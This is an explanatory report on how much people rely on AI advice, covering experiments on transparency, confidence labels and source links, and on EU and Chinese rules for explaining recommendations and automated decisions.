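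Trusting the system the right amount on average is not enough either, because to do better than the system, a user has to know which recommendations to doubt. The selective user accepts 80 recommendations, which matches the system's reliability. But a user who accepted 80 at random would make only 68 right decisions, 64 by accepting correct recommendations and 4 by rejecting wrong ones.

Researchers adapt these counts to tasks without an "accept" button. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, defines overreliance as missing the errors in a flawed text and underreliance as doubting or correcting an error-free one.

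When there are more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that chooses among 1,000 possible answers and is right 10 per cent of the time. Two people rely on it perfectly, accepting every correct answer and solving the other cases themselves, but their results are very different. One is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent with the system. The other is right 50 per cent of the time alone and reaches 55 per cent with the system.

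Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose a system recommends approving loans for two applicants with identical records, and one repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the lender was right to trust the system in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing distinguished the applicants beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the user relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the system or their own judgment, given what the user could know. By that standard, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and cannot spot the system's errors is sensible to accept all its recommendations if it is right 80 per cent of the time.

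### A more transparent adviser

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, along with conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

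Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed the weight the adviser gave each factor. The high-transparency display also showed the adviser's scores, the conditions it had taken into account and the vehicle it preferred on each factor. When the adviser was wrong, it had missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect, and a careful student could find the mistake on the high-transparency display.

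| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Accuracy, calculated from these rates | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The last row weights the two rates by how often the adviser was right, so the figure for low transparency is 0.75 × 86 + 0.25 × 72 = 82.5. Students had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without advice. With high transparency they did better than that, and better than the adviser, which was right 75 per cent of the time, although some of the gain over the practice missions may have come from experience.

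Almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the display now contained the evidence against them. Tatasciore and colleagues analysed this with two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) from a general tendency to agree (bias):

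sensitivity = z(correct advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(correct advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative bias means a tendency to agree. With high transparency, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39. Students became better at telling good advice from bad, which should have helped them reject more errors, but they also became more inclined to agree, so they accepted wrong advice about as often as before.

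An experiment by Hussein and colleagues, in which 32 people worked with a simulated swarm of drones, is more favourable to transparency. According to Eloy and colleagues, trust based on the swarm's reliability went with more reliance on it and fewer rejections of its recommendations, while trust based on transparency went with more correct rejections. One plausible reason is that people who trust a system for its good results stop looking for errors, while those who trust it because they can see its reasoning keep looking. But these results are correlations from a small sample, and Tatasciore and colleagues, with about four times as many participants, found no increase in correct rejections.

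### When a confidence label helps

About half of Tatasciore and colleagues' students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that the adviser was right 90 per cent of the time when highly confident and 60 per cent when somewhat confident. The labels did not improve accuracy overall, though students used them. They rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident", but only 64 per cent of that labelled "highly confident". They also accepted correct advice less often when it was labelled "somewhat confident".

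The labels were hard to use well because even the less confident advice was usually right. In every 100 missions, the adviser was highly confident in 50 and right in 45 of them. It was somewhat confident in the other 50 and right in 30. A student who rejected all the advice with the lower label would make 45 + 20 = 65 right decisions, ten fewer than by accepting all the advice. The label was useful only as a signal to look more closely, which takes effort.

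Confidence information worked better in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots received advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule, and some pilots said they did. Confidence information also helped in a study by Kunze and colleagues, which Eloy and colleagues report. A simulated heartbeat showed how certain a self-driving car was, and drivers who saw it took over faster before a collision.

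*How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) suggests that confidence and performance figures may do more than explanations to keep users vigilant. In these three experiments, such figures helped when a low value gave the user a clear reason to act. A subscriber has no such reason when a film service shows "87 per cent match" for one film and "84 per cent match" for the next.

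### Deleting files on a system's advice

In *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration*, Göbel, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested Dare2Del, an assistant that suggests computer files to delete. Students archived theses in a fictitious university library while Dare2Del made 12 suggestions. Half of the suggestions came with an explanation, for example that the file was a duplicate. The 61 participants in the first experiment could not check the explanations, but the 33 in the second and the 73 in the third could look through the file system to do so.

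Explanations increased acceptance in all three experiments but increased trust only in the third. The researchers' statistical models imply the following acceptance rates for a typical participant's first suggestion, if it concerned an unfamiliar file:

| Experiment | Could participants check? | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5% | 72% |
| 2 | Yes | 76% | 84% |
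| 3 | Yes | 46% | 73% |

The explanations had by far the largest effect when participants could not check them. Göbel and colleagues conclude that these participants accepted the suggestions blindly, without trusting the system. A single sentence was apparently enough reason to delete a file when they had no other information. A trust questionnaire would not have detected this effect, because average trust did not change.

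In the third experiment, people also checked the file system less often when they received an explanation. This did no harm, because the explanations were always correct in the experiments that allowed checking. For the same reason, the experiments could not show whether people would reject bad advice. If Dare2Del had wrongly called a file a duplicate, people who checked less would have been less likely to catch the error.

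### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, a system claims that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and the user must decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The user can then catch mistakes even if the system is less accurate than the user.

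A user can confirm that a maze has a way out by checking a path drawn through it, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. If the user instead wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, because the user cannot compare it with the others. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would work.

Most explanations of AI systems describe the factors behind an output, which may not help the reader check whether it is right. For example, a system might highlight the words of praise that led it to classify a film review as positive, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The explanation could be faithful, in that those words did influence the system, and still make the wrong answer more convincing. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a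 single decision.

They support this argument with results from 29 decision tasks in earlier studies, which they checked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. Explanations clearly produced it in five tasks, including maze solving and trivia questions, and in all five people could verify the answer. In 21 tasks, the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and there was no complementary performance.

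The other three tasks include two from Bansal and colleagues (2021), on judging the sentiment of reviews and on logical reasoning. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they also did so without explanations, when they saw only its recommendations and confidence. The 21 unsuccessful tasks include one from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people predicted apartment prices with a model that showed how much each feature counted. Fok and Weld also cite this study as evidence that decisions don't differ significantly when people use a model they can follow directly instead of an opaque one with added explanations. This weakens the case for simple models as an aid to individual decisions, though they may still help an auditor find faults.

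The pattern across the 29 tasks is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Tatasciore and colleagues' later experiment is harder to reconcile with their argument. Its high-transparency display let students compare the adviser's calculations with the map, and accuracy rose, as Fok and Weld would predict, but students did not catch more of the adviser's errors. They may have used the display mainly to confirm advice that already looked right, or checking may still have been too much work for the 25 seconds they had per mission.

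Film recommendations are difficult to verify. A subscriber can check that a recommended film is a thriller but has to watch it to find out whether they enjoy it. An explanation can help by describing the film accurately, but no explanation can prove that the recommendation is right.

### Chatbots that show their sources

Factual answers are easier to verify, and many chatbots now link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether the links help. They asked 308 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

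The table gives the percentage of answers that participants agreed with, followed by their accuracy. The final column is a calculation that assumes participants would agree at the same rates if Theta were right 80 per cent of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Accuracy, Theta right 80% of the time |
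|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 66.0 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 68.5 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a verifiable explanation should. The best design depends on how reliable the system is. Sources alone produced the highest accuracy in the experiment, but adding an explanation would do better if Theta were right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, people would do better still by accepting all its answers.

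These figures partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. Current chatbots are right far more than half the time on simple factual questions, and people may check less when errors are rare.

Being able to check an answer helps only if people do check it and understand what they find. Even in this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not open any. Some of that difference may arise because people who click are more careful in general.

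Some explanations contained contradictions that showed the answer was wrong. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil at just under half. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since anyone could check the arithmetic from the explanation alone. But only three questions had such contradictions, and a more capable chatbot would probably produce fewer of them, so users would have fewer signs that an answer was wrong.

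Kim and colleagues' experiment used real and mostly accurate sources. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also tested broken and invented links. In an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults, links increased trust in AI search results equally whether or not they were valid. This suggests that many readers treat a link as a sign of quality instead of something to check. The researchers measured trust with ratings of accuracy, completeness and similar qualities, so the result does not show how many people would have acted on a false answer.

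Changing how a chatbot displays its sources can make people look at them more. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. People moved the pointer over source cards an average of 33 times when the cards appeared in a sidebar beside the text, but only 5 times when they had to open a list first. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. In every layout, people clicked through to read a source less than once per exchange, even though the task required them to cite at least four. He and Liu did not test whether a sidebar helps people reject wrong answers.

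AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, which gives users even more to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed an agent's work and sometimes approved wrong results. Six participants explained that the process had seemed reasonable, and four cited the evidence on the screen. One said, "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." The design that led to the most accurate reviews also took the longest. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a similar result, that written reasoning with highlighted passages can help people recognise correct answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

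### When a full explanation is out of reach

People may have to trust some systems without understanding them. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly, because finding common ground takes time.

They treat knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain something new, the explainer must find a concept that the listener already knows and connect it to the new idea. The explainer does not know in advance which concepts they share, so they try one after another. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is:

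expected attempts = explainer's concepts ÷ (shared concepts + 1)

An expert with 300 concepts who shares 29 of them with the listener needs about 10 attempts on average. With two shared concepts, the average is 100. The formula also implies that explaining gets harder as the expert's knowledge grows, unless the shared knowledge grows too.

Each attempt at an explanation takes time, and each failure suggests that the two sides have less in common than they had thought. Suppose the listener begins with no idea how much they share, so that every amount is equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of success. If it fails, the chance for the second is about one in three. If a successful explanation is worth 10 minutes of the listener's time and each attempt takes 4, the first attempt is worthwhile because its expected benefit is 5 minutes, but the expected benefit of the second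 is only 3.3 minutes. It is therefore reasonable for the listener to give up after one failure, even if a second attempt would have worked.

The listener must then reject the advice or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues worry that chatbots make accepting it too easy, because a fluent but false explanation can win people's trust and make them less likely to ask for explanations later. Göbel and colleagues found that explanations reduced checking, which is consistent with this worry.

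The model shows that explanations can fail, but not how often they do in practice. It also concerns a complete connection between the system's knowledge and the user's, which users often don't need. For example, a person can check a path through a maze without knowing how the system found it. A subscriber can understand that a studio's payment put film B first without learning how the service calculates genre match. The argument is strongest for cases such as a medical prediction from a large AI model, where nobody can state the deciding factors briefly and the patient can't check the answer.

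### Trusting a record instead of an explanation

Truong and colleagues propose basing trust on independent verification and a record of good results. People trust a calculator because it has always been right, though few could explain its circuits. The researchers think this approach may favour specialised systems, whose reliability is easier to establish than that of a system that does everything.

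People already form such judgements from experience, sometimes on very little evidence. By the end of Göbel and colleagues' third experiment, after only 12 suggestions, participants accepted suggestions without explanations about as readily as those with them. Even if all 12 had clearly been correct, a system that is right only 78 per cent of the time would get 12 in a row right about one time in 20.

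An auditor can collect far more evidence than any single user. A subscriber who liked 16 of 20 recommended films can conclude only that the service's success rate for them is probably between 58 and 92 per cent. An auditor who found 800 successes in 1,000 fairly sampled cases could narrow the range to 77 to 82 per cent. Institutions can also lend a system their reputation. The health-app users whom Ryan and colleagues interviewed expected this of doctors and the US Food and Drug Administration. Users then have to trust the institution, so its independence and competence matter as much as the system's.

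A good record has limits even when the auditor is honest. It may no longer apply after the developer retrains the system, and an average can hide poor results for some groups, such as subscribers who have watched only two films. Users also cannot use the record to identify which recommendations are wrong. Fok and Weld point out that a user who relies on past performance alone cannot do better than the system. In the example of 100 recommendations, such a user would accept all of them and be right 80 times, while the selective user is right 90 times.

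An audit can help users with individual decisions if it breaks down the system's record by something they can see. Suppose the film service labels paid recommendations, and an auditor finds that 10 of 25 paid recommendations suited the subscriber, compared with 70 of the other 75. A subscriber who rejected every paid film and accepted the rest would make 70 + 15 = 85 right decisions out of 100, without any explanation of how the ranking works. If 15 of the 25 paid films had suited the subscriber, the same rule would reject more good films than bad ones, and the label would only be a reason to look more closely.

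## What does the law require services to tell their users?

European Union law requires online platforms to describe in general terms how they choose recommendations. It also requires organisations to explain each important decision that an automated system makes about a person. A film suggestion rarely counts as important, so a film service usually does not have to explain a particular ranking.

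### Describing how a recommender system works

Article 27 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. A platform must name the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change those criteria. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call the act the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. The duty is not limited to the largest platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023), although the act exempts most small companies.

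These requirements all concern operating rules. The film service could meet most of Article 27's requirements by naming its three factors in one sentence. It would also have to explain why genre counts most, but it would not have to publish the figure of 0.5 or say why film B ranked first tonight.

Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer a version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling, according to the European Parliament's summary of the act. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone, for example to predict their tastes.

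This option removes personalisation but not necessarily commercial influence. In the film formula, the terms for genre match and for what similar users liked both depend on the subscriber's viewing history. Without them, only the promotion term remains, so film B would score 0.20 and film A zero. Unless the service added an impersonal term, such as overall popularity, this option would rank films only by what their studios had paid.

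China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, impose similar duties and in some respects go further. Providers must tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Providers of any size must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their characteristics, whereas Article 38 applies only to very large services. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's interests, the provider must explain it. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state, and providers must promote "mainstream" values, so the rules also help the government control content.

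### Explaining a decision about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This right applies at least when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of credit.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR required an explanation of a particular decision. It mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) distinguish prospective transparency, which tells people in advance how a system will use their data, from retrospective transparency, which lets them trace how it reached a decision. They found it unclear how detailed a "meaningful" explanation had to be.

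The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

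*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, says a company that assesses credit automatically must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The person must be able to understand the decision and challenge it.

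Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not learn from it what happened in their case. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, as the data-law site datenrecht.ch notes. A lender might meet the requirement with an explanation like this invented one: "We used your income and your payment history. Two late payments last year lowered your score to 580, and our limit is 600. Without them it would have been 640." The applicant can then check whether the payments were late and knows what to dispute.

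The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible but inaccurate justification. A lender that cited low income when it had refused a loan because of late payments would not be describing its real procedure. Companies whose models are too complex for anyone to follow can still find counterfactuals, but they may struggle to state the principles behind the result. Simple models of the kind Rudin recommends therefore have a legal advantage.

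Companies often refuse to explain a decision because the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice has ruled that a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### What the AI Act adds

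The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it in their work. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer. Many duties apply only to high-risk systems, including those that Annex III lists by use, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that help them interpret its output and understand its limitations (Article 13). Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them (Article 26). Some duties also apply to systems that are not high-risk. Under Article 50, for example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound and text in a way that machines can detect.

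The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The dates are now as follows.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a chatbot is AI (Article 50) | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content (Article 50) | Anyone who checks for the mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August |
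| Explain an individual decision (Article 86) | The person affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts about older systems |
| Give instructions for Annex III systems (Article 13) | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Disclose the use of an Annex III system (Article 26) | The person affected | 2 December 2027 |

For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the instructions are due from 2 August 2028.

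Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions that are based on Annex III systems, other than those for critical infrastructure, and that have legal or similarly significant effects the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output.

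The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR already entitles the person to an explanation. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the new right will have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

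### Did the postponement delay Article 86?

The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026.

But the right may have almost no effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules apply (2 December 2027 for Annex III systems), unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts the deployer of every Annex III system in use today from the whole act except its prohibitions, and therefore from Article 86. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.

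Someone who wanted an explanation now could argue that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86 and must have meant it to have some effect. Even if a court agreed, a bank might lack the information to give a good explanation, because its software supplier does not have to provide the Article 13 instructions until December 2027. Until this is resolved, someone refused credit by an automated system has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

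### What the film service would have to disclose

Most of these duties do not apply to a film suggestion. A film suggestion has no legal or similarly significant effect, so the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions does not cover it. The service must still tell subscribers which personal data it collects and why. Film recommendation is not listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so neither the high-risk duties nor Article 86 apply. Fabbri, in a dissertation on the regulation of recommender systems, asks whether leaving these systems out of the Act was a missed opportunity. If the service added a chatbot that suggested films, it would have to tell users that the chatbot was AI, but it would not have to explain why the chatbot had chosen film B.

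Even Article 27 may not apply, because it covers only online platforms. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public at the users' request. A video site where anyone can upload films fits this definition, but a service that licenses and selects its own catalogue probably does not.

If the film service did count as a platform, its terms and conditions would have to mention paid promotion if that was one of the main parameters. It would be hard to argue that it wasn't, since promotion carries a fifth of the total weight and can reverse tonight's order. Article 26 of the same act also requires platforms to label each advertisement and identify who paid for it, and Film B's paid placement would probably count as an advertisement.

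Consumer law applies whether or not the service is a platform. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that do not clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking. If a subscriber searched for "thriller" and a payment moved film B up the results, the service would have to say so. It is less clear whether this ban covers the home page, because the subscriber has not searched for anything there. The service could still break the directive's general rule against hiding commercial intent, but only if the concealment was likely to affect a consumer's decision about a transaction. Choosing a film within a flat-rate subscription may not count as such a decision.

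A "Paid promotion" label would probably satisfy these rules. The subscriber would learn that film B's studio had paid, but not that film A would otherwise have come first. None of these laws clearly requires the service to disclose that second fact.

### Enforcement so far

Early enforcement of the Digital Services Act has not focused on the quality of explanations. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over the design of its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision did not concern X's description of how it ranks posts.

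In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom in a case against Meta about recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched them back to the personalised one when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's choice. A service can therefore offer the option Article 38 requires but design it so that few people benefit.

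Enforcement of the AI Act's general transparency duties formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. However, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that supervise certain AI systems, although the deadline had been August 2025. People are supposed to complain to these authorities if a company breaks the act.

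### Disclosure that informs nobody

A company can publish everything the law requires without informing its users. Terms and conditions are especially unlikely to reach people who do not know there is anything to look up. In a 2015 study by Eslami and colleagues, cited by Felzmann and colleagues, 63 per cent of participants were unaware that an algorithm selected the posts in their Facebook feed. More people probably know this today, but few are likely to look for the details in terms and conditions.

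Disclosure can also obscure important information. Felzmann and colleagues found that Google's privacy policy described the types of data the company collected in detail, partly in a very user-friendly way, but was extremely vague about what the company used them for. A company can also release so much material that users can't find the important parts. For example, Google and Facebook let users download their personal data, but the files can be too large and awkwardly formatted for an ordinary person to understand. Even users who understand what a company discloses may have no real choice, because leaving one service can mean giving up several others that depend on it.

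An explanation also does not show that a decision was justified. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that their postcode had lowered their credit score, without showing that postcodes predict whether people repay loans. Wachter and Mittelstadt have therefore proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before making a high-risk decision, a company would have to show why it needs the data and whether its method is accurate.

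BEUC wants to judge explanations by whether they help people exercise their other rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination, for instance, needs to know which factors counted. The invented explanation about late payments would pass this test, but "Our system assessed your application using several factors" would not. BEUC fears that Article 86 could become a formality, and asks for guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions unprompted and require them to give reasons promptly when they refuse. Its test is practical, though as a consumer group it has less reason to dwell on the cost to companies.

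Felzmann and colleagues propose a relational view of transparency, which treats disclosure as communication between a provider and its users. The value of disclosure depends partly on its content and partly on what users learn from it about the provider. By disclosing information, a provider can signal that it is not deceiving people and is willing to answer for what it does. Users then judge that signal against the provider's wider behaviour, including whether it tells the truth, avoids exploiting people who depend on it and accepts responsibility when something goes wrong.

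On this view, "Film B is first because its studio paid" explains the ranking and also gives subscribers a reason to believe the service's other statements, because the service is admitting something it might have preferred to hide. If a newspaper later revealed that the service had left some payments unlabelled, the same sentence would look like an attempt to distract subscribers.

The relational view helps explain why identical information can reassure the users of one company and not those of another. But signals can mislead users: Li and Aral found that links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were broken or invented. Few subscribers have time to study a company's history, and legislators cannot easily write a regulation that requires companies to be trustworthy. The law can make the signal more reliable by having someone check it, as the Court of Justice did when it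 required companies to show their alleged trade secrets to an authority or a court.
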